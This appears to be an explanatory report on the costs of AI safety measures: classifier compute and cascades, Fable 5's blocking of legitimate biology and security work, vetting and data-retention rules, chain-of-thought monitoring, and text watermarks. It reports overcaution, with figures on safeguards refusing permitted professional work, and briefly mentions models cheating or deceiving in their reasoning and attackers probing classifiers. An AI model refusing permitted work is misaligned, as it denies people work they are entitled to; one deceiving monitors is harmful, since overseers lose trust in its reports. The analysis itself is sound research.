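The 23.7% can be roughly reproduced from token counts and prices. In a sample of 1,000 requests to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the average input was about 19,323 tokens and the average answer 607. Inputs are probably so long because they include earlier messages and attached documents. Both classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which sold for 4/15 of Sonnet's price per token, and Sonnet's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens. In units of the price of one Sonnet input token, an average request cost 19,323 + 5 × 607 = 22,358. The classifiers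 added (19,323 + 607) × 4/15, or about 5,315 units, which is just under 24%. The input classifier accounts for 97% of the added cost.

Sharma and colleagues used list prices as a stand-in for compute, so their estimate would be inaccurate if Anthropic's profit margins on Haiku and Sonnet differed.

### Screening an answer as the model writes it

The simplest way to check an answer is to wait until the model has finished it, but then the user has to wait too. At 60 tokens a second, an average answer of 607 tokens takes about ten seconds, and the user sees nothing during that time. Without the check, the first words would appear almost immediately.

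Sharma and colleagues required that users still be able to read answers as they appeared. Their output classifier therefore uses the text so far to predict, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If its score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The classifier stores its intermediate calculations, so it processes each token only once. This takes about as much compute as checking a finished answer, but users wait much less.

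The drawback is that the system can't take back words the user has already read. To test how much this mattered, the team took 10,000 answers to deliberate attempts to obtain chemical-weapons information and cut off those the output classifier caught at the point where it would have intervened. In 117 cases, the text before the cut was already harmful.

### Refusals on ordinary traffic

An early prototype of the classifier system used classifiers as large as the model they guarded and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it useless as a product. For the later version, Anthropic switched to the smaller Haiku, greatly expanded the list of harmless topics in the training data and reset the thresholds. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

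A company with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more of them. Sharma and colleagues found the increase more noticeable on chemistry questions, and false positives in biology have become a serious complaint among researchers. People asking for recipes will probably never encounter a false positive.

### A cheap check first

Most of the compute in this design goes to harmless conversations. A cascade reduces the waste by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap check flags. If the cheap check costs $c_1$ per request, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and a share $p$ of requests goes on to the expensive check, the average cost is

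$$c_1 + p\,c_2$$

Suppose a first check uses 1% of the compute needed for an answer and a second check uses 25%. If the first check runs on all traffic and the second runs only on the 2% that the first flags, the total is 1% + 0.02 × 25% = 1.5%. Running the second check on everything would use 25%.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. The system's first step used little compute and quickly rejected the vast majority of examples that did not contain the object.

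In a cascade, it also matters less if the cheap first check flags a harmless request than if it misses a harmful one. A flagged request just goes on to a second, more expensive check, so the developer can let the cheap check flag many harmless requests without annoying users. But the expensive check never runs on requests that the cheap one passes, so any harmful request among them gets through.

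### How Anthropic reduced the cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at a classifier cascade. The team first replaced the separate classifiers for questions and answers with one that processes both together, because an answer can look harmless without its question. This increased compute by half, since the answers now also needed a Haiku-sized model instead of the smaller one used before.

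The team then built a cascade of two classifiers. The smaller one cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed roughly 10% of traffic on to it. If the smaller classifier costs 1 unit per request, the larger costs 3, and the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. The smaller classifier therefore accounted for about 77% of the total cost, so any large further saving had to come from making it cheaper to run.

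The team replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses the internal numbers, called activations, that Claude computes as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Because the activations already exist, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrated this with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

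In the final system, the probe runs on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system judges those exchanges by a weighted average of the two scores. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the average is about 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units, an eighth of the earlier 1.3. Cunningham and colleagues reported the same eightfold reduction.

| Design | Compute (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
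| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier on everything, larger one on about 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe on everything, classifier on about 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the design in the table that uses the most compute. Relative to the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Some of the reduction also came from a newer, more efficient large classifier rather than from cascading. Moving from the single large classifier to the two-classifier cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4, but the newer classifier would have cut it by a factor of three on its own.

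Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, as a shadow deployment, scoring real requests without blocking any. The system would have refused 0.05% of them. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports an 87% drop from 0.38% a year earlier. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so by that comparison the drop is about a third. The cascade without a probe refused fewer requests still.

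The 1% and the 23.7% have different baselines. Anthropic's summary gives the 1% as the overhead on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, which is much more expensive than Sonnet, so the same check is a smaller percentage of the cost. Haiku 4.5 sells for a third of Sonnet 4.5's price, so running it on 5.5% of Sonnet's traffic would add perhaps 2%. Both the 1% and the 2% are well below the 10% that worried Leike.

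The cheaper system doesn't seem weaker than the older design. Paid testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, though a rate based on a single discovery is very uncertain.

### Safeguards that slow every answer several times over

Other methods change how the model writes its answer, and these can be much slower. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) built one called AlignBeam for companies that fine-tune an open model on specialist data, such as medical notes, and find that it no longer refuses harmful requests. AlignBeam starts three candidate answers, blending the specialist model's predictions with those of a small, well-aligned model for the first few tokens. The specialist model then finishes all three, and another small model picks the safest. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average time per answer rose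 from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds.

| Method | What happens for each answer | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlignBeam, one candidate | A small safe model influences the opening | About 2× |
| Hard prefix | The system forces a fixed opening | 2.4–3.2× |
| RAIN | The model evaluates its own text, rewinds and tries again | 3.8–4.4× |
| AlignBeam, three candidates | Three full answers and a judge | 4.6–6.6× |
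| Proxy Tuning | Smaller models adjust every predicted token | 4.9–5.4× |

Chawla and colleagues took the RAIN figures from the RAIN paper and measured the others themselves on small models and a single graphics processor. A large provider could generate the three candidates in parallel, which would shorten the wait but use the same amount of compute. If compute grows in proportion to time, a fivefold slowdown is a tax of 400% in Leike's unit. AlignBeam also raised refusals from 11.0% to 22.3% on one set of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions.

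Its appeal is that it requires no training, which may suit a company with only a few thousand users.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) describes a safety method that, unlike Anthropic's classifiers, adds no compute when the model runs. It trains a model to refuse in several independent ways, so that the model still refuses if one of them fails. The training takes ten rounds of fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples each. The tax appears as performance loss instead, because the trained models answer fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous. Of 50 such questions, one Llama 2 model answered 36 before the training and 23 after it, while a Llama 3 model went only from 49 to 46.

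### OpenAI's monitorability tax

A developer can also spend extra compute to make a model easier to supervise. A second model can monitor a reasoning model's written steps, known as its chain of thought, for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found this far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and answers.

OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100 and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. It then compared models with equal scores on mathematics, science and coding. A small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and the small model's reasoning was easier to monitor. This is plausibly because a large model can do more of the work in its activations, where nobody can read it.

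The small model needs more inference compute to reach the same score, and OpenAI called that extra compute a monitorability tax. Later in the same announcement, OpenAI used the term for the small loss of capability when a developer with a fixed amount of compute switches to the small model instead of giving the large model more time to reason. Both definitions describe the same tradeoff, measured in compute or in points.

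OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be chance. It also left out the time users spend waiting, which could matter a lot because the method makes a model write more before it answers. OpenAI suggested that accepting the tax may become necessary as models take on higher-stakes work. It has since released much of the test suite and added monitorability results to the system cards of models from o3 to GPT-5.4, so outsiders can follow how readable the reasoning is. Those scores don't measure how much compute OpenAI uses to keep the reasoning readable.

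One of OpenAI's experiments resembles the more expensive stage of a cascade. After a model has answered, the developer asks it a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", and monitors its reasoning as it replies. This improved monitoring, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time, and the developer incurs the extra cost only for answers that deserve a closer look.

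### Who bears the cost

Anthropic wrote that its first classifiers raised compute costs, "making the models more expensive to use". That describes a cost passed on to customers, but a developer can also absorb it. Suppose a customer pays $10 for work that costs the developer $5 in compute. A 24% overhead raises the compute bill to $6.20. The developer can accept a profit of $3.80 instead of $5, or raise the price to $11.20 and risk losing the customer to a rival that charges $10. A 1% overhead would add only five cents to the compute bill.

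Users wait longer if the check has to finish before they see anything, or if the safeguard makes the model write more. Classifiers that run alongside the answer mostly avoid this wait. Lowering the cost of running a classifier doesn't help users whose harmless requests it blocks. If false positives are too common to accept, the developer may delay the release until the classifiers improve.

When chips are scarce, a developer may not be able to buy enough to make up for the classifiers' overhead. With a fixed number of chips and a 24% overhead, it can serve only 1/1.24, or 81%, of the requests it could otherwise handle. It then has to limit usage, slow service at busy times or turn customers away. The temptation to switch off a safeguard grows with its overhead. Switching off the 2025 classifiers would free almost a fifth of the chips that serve customers, compared with about 1% for a system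 with a 1% overhead.

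## Legitimate biology and security work blocked by Claude's safeguards

A classifier that adds 1% to the cost of an answer can still prevent a virologist from getting one. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards blocked almost all biology requests and many security requests, including those from people who develop medicines or defend computer networks. The model could do this work, so these users lost access to capabilities it already had.

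### Catching more threats by blocking more harmless requests

A classifier scores some harmless requests as high as dangerous ones because the work looks the same. A scientist making a live vaccine, for example, has to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Lowering a classifier's blocking threshold lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more harmless ones.

When dangerous requests are rare, safeguards block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous and the system blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block about 500 harmless ones and at most one dangerous one.

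The last few threats are the hardest to catch without blocking harmless requests. Suppose 100 of every ten million requests are dangerous. A strict setting that catches 99% of dangerous requests and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones would stop 99 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. A more lenient setting that catches 80% and blocks 0.1% would stop 80 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. The strict setting therefore blocks about 2,100 more harmless requests for each of its 19 extra catches. That is worthwhile if one of the 19 would have led to an epidemic, but not if all of them came from curious people with no laboratory.

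The blocks also affect some fields more than others. If biology makes up 2% of traffic and all the false positives are in biology, the 500 blocked requests come from 2,000 biology questions. The safeguards would then block a quarter of biology questions, although the rate across all traffic would still be 0.5%.

### What Fable 5 passes to a weaker model

Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organizations. It is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5's new classifiers screen for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on building frontier AI models, and distillation (using Claude's output to copy its abilities into another model).

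When the safeguards trigger in Anthropic's own apps, the app automatically switches to Opus 4.8, the fallback model at launch, and notifies the user. Software that calls Fable 5 through the API gets a refusal unless its developer has set up this fallback. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

Anthropic made the classifiers broad to save time. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) described the fallback as covering "every topic related to biology and cybersecurity" so that customers could have the model sooner for everything else. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The broad classifiers reduced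 the delay for programmers but increased the performance loss for biologists, who got a weaker model.

Anthropic treats biology so strictly partly because of an exercise described in its *System Card* (2026) for the two models. Six teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense for rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

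Six teams is a small sample, and the task was to protect a crop. But if the model can stand in for a rare specialist in defensive work, it may do the same for a weapons program. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

Users can trigger a block without asking anything sensitive. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check files, web search results and anything else the model reads. After switching to the Opus model, the conversation stays there until the user changes it back. It may then switch again, because the original request is still in the conversation.

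Some users now pay for blocked requests. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for a request that a classifier blocked before the model wrote anything. By September it charged for these requests if the classifier blocked them over biology, distillation or frontier AI development, saying this would disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. A biologist whose request goes to Opus therefore pays for both the blocked attempt and the answer.

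Anthropic justified charging in those categories by saying that its false positive rates were lowest there. But it intends to block "dual-use" requests, those that could serve either medicine or a weapon, and counts a block as a false positive only when the request is very likely harmless. Blocking a chemist's legitimate request for help designing a heart drug can therefore count as correct, and the false positive rate can be low even if the classifier blocks most professional biology.

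### What benchmark testers and users saw

The effect of the blocks depends heavily on what a test covers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, scored Fable 5 twice, once including the answers that Opus 4.8 gave after a block and once counting every block as a failure.

| Test | With Opus 4.8 answering blocked questions | With blocked questions counted as failures |
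| --- | --- | --- |
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

Most users would never notice a loss of 0.22 points. On GPQA, a public knowledge test written by scientists, the difference is 37.6 points, so the classifiers must have blocked more than a third of the questions. Vals AI also found that the system refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

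Evaluators found that the classifiers intervened on about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The classifiers often flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched models partway through. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested.

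Other accounts from June vary with who was using the model. The trade publication pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting, and notes that Anthropic was promoting the model's abilities in drug discovery, work that the public version passes to an older model. A developer writing on the blog of WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, had never seen the biology classifier fire, but the cybersecurity classifier had fired twice, both times on harmless security-related questions.

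### How far Anthropic has loosened the blocks

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote its rules for which biology requests its classifier should block, asked inside and outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests without missing more dangerous ones. Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its testing. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results should rarely see one now.

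Anthropic also said the new classifier would still generally block harmful and dual-use research. If both statements are right, roughly 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were on requests Anthropic now considers safe to answer. However, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, applies the 85% only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. By that description, the figure shows little about what share of all blocks were unnecessary. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

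The same announcement reports about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity classifiers in Claude Code. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Fable 5.1 still may not write programs that exploit vulnerabilities, do penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), or search compiled programs for flaws. A company that tests its clients' defenses may therefore see almost no improvement. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still described the safeguards on its generally available models as blocking most cybersecurity work.

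### Access for vetted biologists and security teams

Vetting is an attempt to judge the person as well as the request. A question about growing a virus could come from a vaccine laboratory or an attacker, and a classifier can't distinguish them from the question alone. A vetting program can, if it has already checked the laboratory.

Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government to give approved professionals access to Mythos models with safeguards designed for research and development. In late August, about eleven weeks after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, it was available only to a set of US organizations. By November, life scientists could apply for access to its successor, Mythos 5.2.

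Security teams have had ways to get access for longer, through Project Glasswing for organizations that protect critical software and through the Cyber Verification Program. In October, Anthropic expanded the verification program to three levels of access, so a team can apply for the one that suits its work.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives some idea of what a rejected applicant misses. It compares Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5, a less capable model tested without its safeguards.

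| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Rediscovering known software vulnerabilities | 89.6% | 81.3% |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% | 67.6% |

The gap is modest in protein design and larger in security. But the public version of Opus 5.5 also has safeguards, so an unvetted security team may get much less than the right-hand column shows.

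OpenAI has made a similar choice. According to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. It offers less restricted access to select institutions that have service agreements with it and meet its biosafety and security criteria. A two-person start-up without a university's biosafety office and legal department would probably struggle to qualify.

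### Amodei's claim that rivals exploit the strictness

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company loses business because of its biology safeguards. He made the point in an October post replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, as reported in Constantin (2026), *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*. Amodei wrote that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use this to sell against Anthropic. He also said that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

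The claim about the jokes is easy to believe, since testers saw nearly every biology question fail in June. The claim about rivals is plausible but harder to check. Amodei was defending his company against a critic, so he had a reason to emphasize its sacrifices. OpenAI's own restrictions also limit how much its salespeople can promise a biologist. A rival could still win customers by blocking somewhat less or approving them faster.

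Anthropic also does its own biology research, and in September it opened an AI-powered laboratory (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*). Its staff can use abilities that most outside biologists can't, and it had just published protein designs by Mythos 5.1 with a success rate of nearly 50%, where 10–15% is typical. Blocked biologists could reasonably suspect that the restrictions also protect Anthropic from competition, though the evidence doesn't favor that explanation, because the strict safeguards came before the lab and Anthropic has since been giving more outside scientists access. Anthropic will still have a conflict of interest as long as it decides who gets it.

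### The 30-day retention rule

Another condition on Fable affects even customers whose requests no classifier would flag. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept all prompts to and responses from Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. This changed nothing for ordinary consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but it did affect businesses with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which Anthropic stores nothing.

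The rule is a safety measure. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets past the classifier, or spread an espionage campaign over many sessions. A system that discards each request after checking it can't connect them. Anthropic also said that it wasn't trying to obtain training data and never trains on business customers' data without permission. It then designed a replacement that leaves the data with the customer, which supports this.

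Many customers disliked the rule. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, called it a huge adjustment. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because its secret questions would have stayed on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses generally understood the reason for the rule, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model under those terms. A bank, for example, may have to notify its customers and change contracts before another company can store their data.

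Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan the records for patterns of misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, though customers who store the records themselves pay their cloud provider for storage.

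CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pressure from businesses. "Drops" in the title is too strong, since the new system keeps the monitoring and changes who holds the data. Competition may also have played a part, as The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

Until the new system is ready, eligible businesses can use Fable with zero data retention, so Anthropic can't look for patterns across their requests. Anthropic had written that checking each interaction separately was not enough, and that some misuse involves stolen business credentials. Large, identifiable companies are probably less risky than anonymous users, but by Anthropic's own reasoning, zero retention leaves a gap in its safeguards. In November, Anthropic still allowed some security customers to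 use Mythos 5.2 with zero retention while they waited for the new system.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connected the rule to Anthropic's sales. He pointed to a discussion of Fable's data retention on page 49 of the S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which he considered poor growth by the company's standards. He also thought Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI.

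Mowshowitz listed the retention issue alongside other causes: customers had disliked three Opus models in a row, Anthropic had pulled Fable 5 from circulation for a time, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and some people claimed that summer is a slow season for AI use. Anthropic probably lost some sales because of the retention rule, since it changed the rule after customers complained, but the revenue figure isn't enough to tell how many.

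### DALL·E 2 and its less restricted rivals

The same problem of evidence arises in an earlier case, OpenAI's 2022 restrictions on DALL·E 2, which were stricter than those on Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two rival image generators that saw wider adoption. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike offered this as an example of how a safety measure can lose customers, but cautioned that it was only a correlation because the products differed in several other ways. For instance, people could run Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, for free on their own computers, which would have attracted users whatever its content rules.

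Isolating the restrictions' effect on sales would require selling the same model with and without them. Fable and Mythos almost meet this condition, but Anthropic sells Mythos only to customers it has vetted, so buyers can't freely choose between them. The launch of Fable 5.1 doesn't isolate the effect either, because Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity safeguards, relaxed the retention rule, improved the model and cut the cost of typical use by about 25% in the same announcement. If sales rose afterward, any of these changes could be the reason.

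Blocked customers' alternatives have also changed since 2022, when someone whose picture DALL·E 2 refused to draw could switch to a less restricted product of similar quality. A biologist who leaves Anthropic for OpenAI will face biology safeguards there too and have to fill out another application. Security work may be closer to the 2022 case. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matches Mythos at exploiting software vulnerabilities. If GLM-5.3 has looser safeguards, security teams blocked by Fable's safeguards can use it instead, but so can the attackers Anthropic's safeguards are meant to stop.

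## Text watermarks at OpenAI and Google

A safety measure can drive away a developer's customers even if it blocks nothing and makes no answer worse. A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's word choices that lets software detect later that the model probably wrote the text. It can help a teacher recognize an AI-written essay or a website find automated propaganda. OpenAI had one ready for ChatGPT by about 2023 but kept it off for three years while its staff argued over whether users would leave. Google put one into its Gemini chatbot and found that users rated the answers the same with or without it.

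In Christiano's 2019 scheme, watermarking fits better under coping with AI's effects on the world than under alignment. Developers still face the same choice as with other parts of the alignment tax, because a rival that skips watermarking may gain an advantage.

### How the pattern gets into the text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a random number determines which one is chosen. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark replaces the random number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers see nothing unusual, but software that has the key can repeat the computation and check whether the words fit it.

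The best-documented version is SynthID-Text, from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe it as a tournament between candidate tokens. One round works like this:

1. The system combines the key with the last four tokens to get a seed.
2. The seed assigns every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, as if by a coin flip.
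3. The system draws two candidates according to the model's own probabilities.
4. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a tie goes to either at random.

Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. The two draws produce the same word 52% of the time, and then the scores change nothing. In the other 48% of cases the candidates differ, and the winner has a score of 1 unless both words scored 0, so its average score is 0.75. Over all cases, the chosen word's average score is

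$$0.52 \times 0.5 + 0.48 \times 0.75 = 0.62$$

Text written by a person averages 0.5 because people choose their words without the key. The scores change with the preceding words, so the tournament favors "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in another, and overall "overcast" still appears 60% of the time.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds per token, each with its own set of scores. In the simplest version of the detector, the score of a text is the average over all of them:

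$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{mT} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $m$ the number of rounds, and $g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$ the score of token $x_t$ in round $\ell$ under the seed $r_t$.

An average like this needs many words to be convincing. With one round, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts would catch only about half of the marked ones after 100 choices like the one above, and about 99% after 400.

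Text can't be watermarked where only one word is right. For example, after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", both candidates will be "Mathematica". The watermark is therefore weaker in mathematics and code than in essays.

Editing also weakens the watermark. SynthID-Text scores each token based on that token and the four before it, so replacing one token spoils its own score and the next four. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only about $0.75^5$, or 24%, of the original scores remain.

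### The tool OpenAI didn't release

In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had debated a ChatGPT watermark internally for roughly two years and that the tool had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," said a person familiar with the project. According to internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective "when enough new text is created by ChatGPT". Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, quoted the passage in *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), and a reader objected that "enough" might mean several books' worth of text.

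OpenAI's later figures suggest that detection needs a few pages of text at most. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports tests of textGrain, the watermark OpenAI announced in October 2026. At a target of 1% false alarms, its detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (around 150 words) and about 95% of passages twice as long. It would probably find the mark in an unedited term paper. The 2023 tool may have performed differently, though.

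OpenAI ran two surveys in April 2023. In the first, people around the world supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and almost 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a competitor did not. The software developer Willison (2024) quoted these figures on his blog and concluded that a watermark was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, since a determined cheat could choose another model.

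Later accounts made the result sound worse for OpenAI than it was. The Journal's opening paragraphs, which OODA Loop's *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* reproduces, say that nearly a third of loyal users "would be turned off". BGR's *OpenAI has a tool that can tell if you use ChatGPT* (2024) says about a third of users would give up the chatbot altogether. The users had only said they would use it less. If 30% of users each cut back by a fifth, total use would fall by 6%, and people don't always do what they say in surveys. But 6% would still be a large loss for a measure that brings in no revenue.

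### OpenAI's stated reasons

In an August 4 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI explained that it had prioritized watermarks for images and audio because those media were widely thought to be riskier. It also listed three problems with watermarking text.

The watermark survived small changes such as paraphrasing, but was easy to remove by translating the text or rewording it with another model. A user could also remove it by asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. This presumably works because each token choice depends on the preceding tokens, including those characters, so deleting them changes the scores the detector computes.

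OpenAI's research also suggested that the watermark could affect some groups more than others, for example by stigmatizing AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. The concern was that people who had used ChatGPT legitimately would be found out. Detectors that guess from style instead of using a watermark have a different problem. Dathathri and colleagues note that they may wrongly flag more non-native writers. A watermark detector doesn't judge style, so it doesn't have this bias against people who wrote without help.

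The last problem was false positives, human texts that the detector attributes to ChatGPT. If universities checked ten million honest essays and the detector was wrong about one in a thousand, they would accuse 10,000 innocent students. OpenAI was considering signed metadata as an alternative, because a cryptographic signature can't appear by accident on a human text.

Employees who wanted to release the tool said internally that such objections were minor compared with the good it could do. They had a reasonable case on the ease of removal. A teacher commenting on the Daily Nous post compared watermarks to speed limits, which slow most drivers even though some ignore them, and said that very few students who cheat bother to hide it. False accusations are a stronger objection. OpenAI could have made them rarer with a stricter threshold, but the detector would have missed more of ChatGPT's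 text.

OpenAI's update doesn't mention losing users, though the Journal's sources described staff as torn between transparency and the wish to attract and keep them.

### Google's live test on Gemini

Google tested its watermark on Gemini users by randomly sending a fraction of their queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the ordinary one. Dathathri and colleagues analyzed about 20 million of the answers, comparing how often users pressed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for each model.

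The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences favored the watermarked model but were small enough to be due to chance. Most of the 20 million answers probably got no rating, but a test this size should still have revealed a drop in quality that ordinary users cared about.

In a smaller study, paid raters compared marked and unmarked answers that one of Google's open Gemma models gave to 3,000 requests for simple explanations. They too showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

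The operating cost was also small. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, watermarking raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%, which adds about a twentieth of a second to a 500-token answer. The extra work doesn't grow with the size of the model, so the percentage is smaller for larger commercial systems. By comparison, Anthropic's first safety classifiers added 23.7% to the compute.

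Dathathri and colleagues did find one drawback, which is that watermarked answers to the same question are more alike than unwatermarked ones, because the same preceding words always produce the same scores. Someone who asks for ten different slogans might be slightly worse off.

OpenAI also found that its tool didn't affect the quality of ChatGPT's writing, according to BGR's account of the Journal report. A European Commission (2026) study of marking methods concluded that they don't significantly lower text quality and need little compute compared with generating the text.

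### Users who don't want to be detected

Google's result and OpenAI's 2023 survey are compatible because they measured different things. Thumbs-up ratings measure whether an answer was good. OpenAI's question was closer to whether a student would switch to another chatbot on learning that a teacher could identify the essay as AI-written. Watermarking barely reduces quality, and the users OpenAI feared losing would be those who value text that nobody can trace.

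Some of those people are cheating, but another Daily Nous reader pointed to business users whose work would lose value if others knew that AI had helped with it. A government office might reject an equally good report only because a detector flags it. CEPA, a policy institute, objects that a watermark shows that AI touched a text but not how much of the thinking a person did. An author who dictated every idea and had the model phrase them would look the same as one who typed a one-line prompt.

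The fear of being detected also depends on who has the detector. In August 2024, Google's detector was in beta testing and not widely available, so a student using Gemini had little to worry about. A developer that keeps its detector private can watermark every answer and lose few users, but the watermark is then of little use to teachers.

### EU and California rules

In the 2023 survey question, the rival didn't mark its text. A law that binds every provider removes much of the rival's advantage, and since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine. According to Anthropic, it and about 190 other signatories, including several major AI developers, have signed a code of practice on how to do this. Models launched before that date have a transition period. Assistive uses are exempt, and the European Commission study suggests that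 this exception may cover standard editing and grammar correction of a person's own text. The law can have little effect on an open-weight model that a user runs at home.

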